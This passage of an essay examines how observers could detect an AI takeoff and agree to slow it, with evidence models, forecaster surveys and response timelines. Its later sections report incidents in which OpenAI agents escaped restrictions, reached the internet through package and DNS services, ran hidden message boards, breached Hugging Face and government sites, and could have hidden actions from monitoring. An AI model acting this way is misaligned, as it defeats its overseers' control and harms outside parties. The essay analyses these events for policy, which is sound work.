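The exponent of −2/3 comes from how evidence builds up. The first few waits provide almost no evidence, because the pace has hardly changed. After k ideas, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the next wait provides about k²ℓ²/2 units of evidence. Adding these amounts over n ideas gives a total of roughly n³ℓ²/6. For that total to reach a given level, n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², so n is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

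If ideas are an eighth as large, the observer therefore needs about four times as many. But smaller ideas have to arrive about eight times as often to produce the same overall progress, so the observer collects enough of them in about half the time. This is why the observer has more warning when progress is smooth. In the table, "time left" means the time until growth becomes vertical in the model.

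| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | 5% to 95% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

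If progress comes in 1% ideas, the observer can decide when ideas are arriving about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. If it comes in doublings, the pace rises more than tenfold before the observer can decide.

If a response has to be finished before growth becomes vertical, one that takes twelve months would almost always be too late, even with 1% ideas. One that takes six months would almost always be in time with 1% ideas but usually too late with 10% ideas. The deadline for slowing AI may come before growth becomes vertical.

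### Two people watching the same takeoff

Unlike the observer in that test, who makes one decision and has no prior, Mara and Joel start with priors and can update after every idea. Suppose they start at 50% and 1% as before, know everything the ideal observer knows, and won't support a slowdown until they reach 90%. Mara then needs 2.2 units of evidence and Joel needs 6.8.

Li and colleagues give a formula for the average evidence that n waits provide if progress really is accelerating. It adds up

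kℓ − 1 + e^(−kℓ)

for every k from 0 to n − 1. They don't apply it to people with different priors, but the calculation is straightforward. The next table shows when the average evidence first reaches what each person needs, and how much time is then left on average.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Mara reaches 90% | Time left | Joel reaches 90% | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | after 100 ideas | 11.3 months | after 147 ideas | 9.4 months |
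| Raises it by 10% | after 24 ideas | 6.9 months | after 35 ideas | 4.6 months |
| Doubles it | after 7 ideas | 2.9 months | after 11 ideas | 1.0 months |

(The shortcut n³ℓ²/6 gives slightly lower numbers for 1% ideas, about 96 and 139.)

Joel is only about two months behind Mara in every row. With doublings, Mara takes about 16 months to collect the evidence she needs. If evidence kept arriving at the average rate of those 16 months, Joel would need almost three more years. He needs only about two more months because the acceleration has become obvious by then, which also means that little time remains.

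The size of ideas affects how much warning people get far more than the difference between their priors does. When ideas bring doublings rather than 1% improvements, each person loses more than eight months of warning. Even someone as open-minded as Mara may be convinced too late if progress comes in large steps.

These are averages, and the evidence in a single takeoff could be stronger or weaker. After seven doublings, Mara would be at 69% if the evidence were one standard deviation weaker than average, and at 98% if it were one standard deviation stronger.

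Lowering Joel's threshold would help him about as much as giving him Mara's prior. If he were willing to act at 5%, he would be ready after about 90 of the 1% ideas, with 11.8 months left. With doublings, he would be ready after seven, at the same time as Mara.

Mara might be wrong. If progress is steady and each idea is a doubling, the evidence lowers her probability of an acceleration from 50% to 10% after six doublings. That is fewer doublings than she needs to become convinced of a real acceleration, but under steady progress each one still takes 4.5 months, so the six take 27 months. If she had mistakenly persuaded everyone to slow down, it could take them a long time to find out, and even longer if the slowdown delayed new ideas.

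### What a real observer wouldn't know

Nobody has a complete list of ideas or knows the normal rate at which they arrive, so an observer has to estimate that rate from the same record, by comparing later waits with earlier ones. Li and colleagues calculate that having to estimate the rate leaves the observer with about a quarter of the information. Because evidence grows with the cube of the number of ideas, the observer would need about 1.59 times as many ideas (the cube root of four) to make up the difference, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If that factor holds, the average time left falls from 10 months to about 7.5 with 1% ideas, and from 5.6 months to just under three with 10% ideas.

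A long record from before the acceleration would help establish the normal rate of progress, provided people agreed that AI wasn't already contributing to research then. METR's comparison of Anthropic's recent and earlier progress has this problem.

If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every possible acceleration. However long the record, some accelerations are so slight that the data look almost the same as under steady progress. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would miss such an acceleration almost 95% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest first deciding on the smallest acceleration worth detecting.

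The accelerations that are hardest to detect also leave the most time. If each 10% idea sped up the next by only a tenth as much as in the table, an ideal observer would take about five and a half years to notice, and would then have more than eight years left.

People who don't know when the acceleration began have to test for it repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. If they run a test every month on fresh data, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over two years of steady progress is 71%. Demanding stronger evidence each month would reduce that chance but delay the detection of a real takeoff. Li and colleagues do not solve this problem, and they warn against applying their error rates to repeated tests.

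Even a perfect record of shrinking waits wouldn't show why they were shrinking. Joel might accept that progress is accelerating but attribute the acceleration to new data centres. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. That shows heavy use of agents but not how much they contribute to research, and OpenAI acknowledges that its growing computing power complicates the comparison.

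Ideas are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting ideas could reasonably report 719 or 372, or count only the results that a computer has checked. Perhaps very few of the results will help anyone build better AI.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the count. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Mara and Joel could plot the same results and get a curve on her graph and a straight line on his.

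Some measures also stop working when people need them most. METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, but the longest tasks in METR's tests take a person 16 hours, so it can't reliably measure progress beyond that.

Li and colleagues point out that no summary of the record of waits can contain more information than the full record, so counting only model releases, for example, can't bring views together sooner than the times in their table. Other kinds of evidence could do so. A company could give some researchers its newest AI and others an older one, and measure how much faster the first group works, instead of inferring everything from the dates of its discoveries.

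### Measuring the loop today

Even after an experiment like that, Mara and Joel could still disagree about what happens next. One measure of the loop's strength is its elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. The growth rate rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

In the standard model, elasticity is the same at every level of capability, so one good measurement would be enough to predict whether growth will become vertical. Ord argues that without a strong assumption of this kind, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Whether growth becomes vertical depends on how quickly AI would advance through every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Elasticity might be above 1 today but fall when companies run out of useful training data, or be below 1 but rise once AI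 can do some task that had been slowing the rest.

Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to find an elasticity above 1 if a takeoff is under way as if it isn't. Each such finding then provides about 0.7 units of evidence. Mara would need four independent findings to reach 90%, and Joel would need ten. A handful of companies is unlikely to yield ten independent findings.

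Measurements are least useful near the borderline, because they are rough and a small difference in the elasticity there changes the outcome. Ord therefore recommends also looking at other evidence, such as whether the elasticity is rising and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

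His conclusion is less discouraging for Mara and Joel than it sounds, because it is about whether growth would ever become vertical, and they need to know how fast AI will improve over the next year or two. If AI is about to make research five times faster and then stall, a measurement that correctly predicts the speedup is useful even if it can't predict the stall. Local measurements are better suited to predicting short-term progress, though a sudden breakthrough could still make them misleading.

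### What outsiders see, and when

So far, Mara and Joel have seen the same evidence. In practice, the company doing the research sees it first and may never publish it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI research has been automated, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can oversee the work. They include test scores, how researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and incidents in which AI sabotages experiments or hides misbehaviour. Companies would collect most of these internally.

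The figures that companies are happiest to share are often weak evidence. Good test scores help with marketing, but they measure only what AI can do on a test, and companies can leave out bad scores. Companies can share staff surveys without revealing much to competitors, but the researchers surveyed can misjudge how much AI helps them.

A more informative measure would be how a company divides its computing power between training, serving customers and running AI for its own research. A shift towards running AI for research could mean that AI is doing more of the research. But Chan and colleagues consider this information highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how many resources the company has and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.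 European law requires some disclosure, and outsiders can make rough estimates from company spending.

Outsiders can count a company's researchers more easily, using sources such as LinkedIn, but the number may not fall until late in a takeoff. Until AI can do all of the work, it may make each human researcher more valuable, so a company could keep hiring while AI takes over most of its research.

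Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures record automation that has already happened, so by the time the figures look worrying, there may be much less time to act. The figures could also mislead people if one remaining task limits the pace of research. Suppose AI does all of a company's research except choosing which directions to pursue. The measures show almost complete automation but no acceleration, and Joel reasonably concludes that automating research matters less than Mara feared. If AI then learns to choose directions too, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures of automation barely change.

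Joel also has to trust the figures. A company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention, or overstate it to impress investors. The less he trusts the company, the more reports he will need. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could check the figures or collect some of them on the companies' behalf.

They also suggest that governments could receive sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. This would help officials who could impose a slowdown, but it would help less with a voluntary one, because Mara and Joel still wouldn't know what was happening at each other's companies. A rapid acceleration at one company could also go unnoticed in industry totals.

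Delays in reporting can matter more than differences in priors. In the two-person example, Joel's scepticism put him about two months behind Mara, whereas receiving the data three months late would put outsiders a further three months behind. With that delay and doublings, an outsider who started at 50% would, on average, receive convincing data just after growth became vertical. With the same delay and 1% ideas, even an outsider who started at 1% would have about six months left. A year's delay, like that of METR's report on Anthropic, would have been too long in all of these cases.

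### Reading the same signal differently

Sharing every figure immediately still might not get Mara and Joel to agree, because more data can't resolve a disagreement about how to interpret the data.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two people trying to work out which of two claims is true. If each is certain how the truth produces the signals they see, and the signals are informative enough, both expect to end up agreeing. But in an example where each has a different explanation of the signals and is slightly unsure of it, their final beliefs differ whatever the signals turn out to be. When one person finds a long series of signals informative, they know the other considers it uninformative.

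Mara might expect an AI takeoff to shorten the time between new models, while Joel might expect it to show up as AI completing long research projects alone. If new models arrive faster but people still have to supervise every project, Mara could become almost certain that a takeoff has begun, while Joel's view hardly changes. Another year of the same data wouldn't bring them closer, because they disagree about which signs indicate a takeoff.

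*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) finds that people with different priors or different abilities to gather information can keep choosing different actions forever, even if each learns almost as well as they can. This can happen in a "big" world, where there are too many possibilities for people to tell apart, but not in a "small" one. Mara and Joel may therefore be more likely to agree on whether a particular measure has doubled than on whether a takeoff has begun.

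## How beliefs about AI progress have moved so far

Mara and Joel update exactly as the formulas require, but real people may not. Since 2022, researchers have recorded people's forecasts about AI, had some of them argue for months, and checked whether their views moved closer together.

### Months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants were either experts on these subjects or superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually well in earlier competitions. They worked in teams from June to October and could win cash prizes for accuracy. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups were supposed to converge on good estimates but didn't for most risks.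 The AI experts thought AI much more likely to cause human extinction this century than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them alongside so many other topics. By then the institute had run a second study, in April and May 2023, only on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

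At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later, their estimates were 20% and 0.12%, which narrowed the gap in log-odds from 5.8 to 5.3. At least some of that change came from events rather than argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

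The participants also looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Percentage points understate how informative the questions were. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as one that would move a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4% if the answer was alarming, and to 0.4% if it wasn't. The alarming answer would more than triple the estimate but close very little of a 20-point gap.

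A bigger obstacle is that the two sides were waiting for different evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned group were mostly about whether researchers could align AI with human goals, while those most informative to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which Christiano expected to serve as a warning, didn't look likely to change either group's views much. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, so agreement might spread quickly within a group once a few respected members had changed theirs.

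Some sceptics were also closer to supporting action than their probabilities suggest. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". However, the median sceptic's estimate was far below 1%.

### Surprising results

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

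| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 65, enough to make an undecided bystander 98% confident that the experts understood AI progress better. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four. If they count as a single result with a ratio of 2.5, the bystander should be only a little over 70% confident.

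Accurate forecasts of AI test results also didn't show who was right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risks. A superforecaster who did badly on the AI questions therefore had reason to expect faster progress, but little reason to adopt the experts' fears about extinction.

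In 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an early white paper on the panel, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

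The panel's later forecasts give some evidence of convergence. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. The general public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, leaving it further from the experts' than before, which could matter if a slowdown depends on voters.

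The panel's results fit the idea that events persuade people where arguments fail, but they can't prove it, because the panel's members also read arguments during those nine months. The members were also estimating how important AI would be, which is a much less divisive question than whether it will kill everyone.

AI has kept progressing faster than forecasters expected, even as they raised their expectations. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. In spring 2026, panelists expected that by the end of the year AI would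 be able to complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, with 80% success. Before that survey closed, METR had already put one model at just over three hours.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts of test scores were also too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

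People who update correctly should guess too high about as often as too low. Forecasters repeatedly surprised in the same direction are probably updating too little, which delays agreement that a takeoff has begun. The pattern doesn't seem to reflect caution about technology in general, since the tournament's participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far.

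### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has published unusually detailed accounts of how its views have changed. In its 2025 scenario, AI takes over coding and AI research in 2027, although the authors' median dates were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder to arrive in late 2029. That February, the authors judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

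Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, said that many others had also pushed back their AI forecasts over the past year, as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. His remarks appear in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reversed the team's shift toward later dates, moving Kokotajlo's forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as he had assumed. He was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one.

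Forecasts moved slightly again in August, but the largest change came in November, in response to METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. All of them now expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

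That is a big change to base largely on one estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and at 1.3 the scenario would look much further off. Zvi also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks people should have made much of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. But people had reason to discount what the companies said about themselves, and METR was an outsider. If that is why they waited, trusted auditors could help people agree sooner, even when they only confirm what companies have already announced.

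Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have gone the other way, moving their date for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone than full AGI, later between August 2025 and July 2026. But that period includes the months when Kokotajlo's team and many others were also moving their dates later, so the two groups could have moved in the same direction at the same time and still produced these two results.

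The Metaculus forecast date for full AGI has moved little in recent years. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) puts it at 2033 in early 2026, the same as in 2023. The expected wait therefore fell from ten years to seven over that period.

No study has followed people's beliefs through a takeoff. The November update comes closest, because its authors were reacting to a possible self-acceleration as it happened. They revised their forecasts quickly, but they already thought a takeoff likely and had built a model to interpret the data. Someone like Joel could take much longer to change his mind.

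### When AI arrives and how fast it takes off

The panel's forecast of AGI differs sharply from the AI Futures Project's. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' middle estimate is 2050. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a middle estimate of 2047. The experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

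But the two forecasts are about different things. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The survey forecast is for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so it includes the time people take to agree. An intelligence explosion inside a company wouldn't count until the company sold the result and the panelists were convinced. The 2027 and 2050 forecasts may therefore conflict less than they seem to, though few people who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would expect the remaining steps to take another 23 years.

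Knowing when AI will arrive is also not enough to predict how fast it will improve afterwards. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

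METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports eight experts' and ten superforecasters' estimates of the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave new estimates, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so the gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Better-than-human results on day-long tasks wouldn't have had that effect, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

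This is far more convergence than could be expected from the best question in the 2023 study, and it comes from a question much closer to Mara and Joel's dispute. But people may not react to an event the way they say they would. METR treats the results as only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some seem to have understood the question differently. And AI may not outdo researchers on month-long projects until a takeoff is about to begin, which would leave little time to act on the agreement.

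The same people still disagreed widely about what an acceleration would do. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Joel could therefore come to agree with Mara that AI was accelerating and still have a much higher threshold for action, because he expected the acceleration to do less harm.

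Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about less extreme harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%. Both also give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A measure that needs support only from people who expect serious accidents may already have enough.

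### Predictions nobody can score

Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived was part of a wider argument in 2026. Elon Musk had said the same a few weeks earlier, and in May Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said humanity was in its "foothills". According to The Week, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up". Gary Marcus complained that "none of them has actually defined what they mean".

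Marcus has a point. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity, which variously describe it as an intelligence explosion, a merger of human and machine intelligence, or a point beyond which people can't foresee what happens. METR's estimate supports Altman if the word only means that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but Marcus's point that people can still shut AI off counts against Altman if it means that AI has escaped human control. As evidence against a singularity, Marcus also mentions employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. This is relevant if the singularity means an economy transformed by AI, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI research is moving.

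More data won't settle an argument like this, since each side can choose the meaning that suits it. Marcus's own prediction that no singularity will happen this decade has the same weakness unless he says what would prove him wrong. The forecast "AGI 2027" in this year's State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the same problem. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will score the forecast a year from now if it doesn't define AGI. The report does usually include a review of its past predictions, and it lists two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

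Definitions would help with scoring, but they might not bring people's views together, because Mara and Joel could agree on every definition and still start from different views of history. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend mostly on ideas about how technology and history work, not on technical facts. Similarly, the sceptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

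### Learning late what others think

A joint slowdown requires people to know each other's views as well as the evidence, and learning those views can take a long time. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The results came out in September 2026, so readers were learning what researchers had thought 21 months earlier. That same month, as Todd notes, AI appeared to solve one of the Millennium problems, though checking the proof could take years.

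Surveys can be faster than this. The Forecasting Research Institute published the AGI forecasts from its spring 2026 survey on 2 June, about three weeks after the survey closed. But Joel can't learn Mara's view from a panel's median, and most panelists have no power to slow AI down. To learn whether a joint slowdown was possible, someone would have to ask the heads of the leading AI companies and the relevant officials what would persuade them to support one, and get honest answers.

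## How quickly action has followed evidence

OpenAI twice paused training of some of its most advanced models in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Dated records show how long the company took to notice a problem, tell others and act. But it was responding to security incidents, and nobody had to agree that a takeoff had begun. Ozone depletion, COVID-19 and climate change are better guides to what happens when many parties have to act.

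### From the first sign to the shutdown

The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of behaviour that had started two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. This note began the agents' improvised message board. On 26 May an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet, despite OpenAI's restrictions. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security response didn't know about the board.

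OpenAI missed another chance on 27 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A week later the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it by 8 July, and the agents regained internet access and started a new board that day.

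The agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July, according to dates the blogger Dubach relayed. On 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still not knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and admitted its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

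OpenAI took about a day to act once it understood what was happening. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The alarm that led to the shutdown came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Nearly all of the delay came from failing to recognise the problem, even though OpenAI already had the evidence.

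OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were. Security staff see many false alarms, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff rightly dismissed. Still, if people inside one company can take weeks to understand what their own records show, rival companies with less information could easily take longer.

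AI also sped up part of the response. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and advised other defenders to have one ready before an attack.

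### Two pauses and two restarts

OpenAI announced the first training pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This pause was apparently over by the time outsiders heard about it. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments stayed on hold after that.

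OpenAI gave two main reasons for the slowdown: the attack, and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It added that rapid progress in its internal research had made better safeguards more urgent. Acceleration was therefore part of the background, but OpenAI didn't need to decide whether AI was improving itself, because its models had already escaped from their test environments.

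Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement came days after Anthropic insisted its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This is some evidence against the idea that no company will slow down unless its rivals do.

But OpenAI was also protecting itself. Its agents had taken control of part of its cloud systems and, as Axios reports, could read 956 stored secrets. A company has a selfish reason to stop that, whatever its competitors do. If AI were speeding up research without misbehaving, the company would have no such reason to stop it.

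After the attack, OpenAI made a small conditional commitment. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

An incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. An agent without permission to use the live internet was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot. After getting an answer, it sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half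 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That is five times the 30-minute limit, if the limit applied to this alert, but far shorter than 54 days. Monitoring had improved a great deal since July, but the July response, though in effect, had not fully worked. The incident happened only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI then decided to pause all other training of its most capable models, along with their testing and tool use. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) puts the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but that count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI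 had stopped only one run. If the wider pause began on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

The table counts days from the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July and from the chatbot incident on 20 September.

| What OpenAI did | Hugging Face attack | Chatbot incident |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the activity | 8 days | Same day |
| Started stopping it | 8 days | Same day |
| Announced a wider pause in training | 38 days | About 5 days |
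| Restarted training | 48 days (largest run) | 11 days |
| Announced the restart | 52 days | 33 days |

The last two rows would matter most to a rival. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the second restart to 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. OpenAI hadn't promised anyone advance notice, so it broke no agreement. But if Mara and Joel had agreed to pause together and she had restarted in the same way, he could have stayed paused for three weeks after her company had resumed training.

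Outsiders also had limited means of checking whether the safeguards were ready. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and it fixed the flaws they found before restarting. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

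Some disclosures took much longer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents using the site as a message board. In June, OpenAI agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government in September, two to four months later depending on the exact dates.

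The incidents involving American government websites also happened in the summer and became public on 25 September. In one, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

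OpenAI was still searching old records during these delays, so they don't necessarily mean that it hid what it knew. In a 28 July update to its first statement about the attack, OpenAI (2026) described "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Early disclosures about a takeoff could be similarly incomplete even if a company reported everything it had found.

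Neither pause would have slowed a takeoff much. Together they lasted at most 25 days, and OpenAI stresses that the first did not stop all research. Even if every company had stopped completely for 25 days, that would have delayed an intelligence explosion by less than a month. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly, but weak evidence that it would stop for long enough to slow a takeoff much.

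### When several parties have to act

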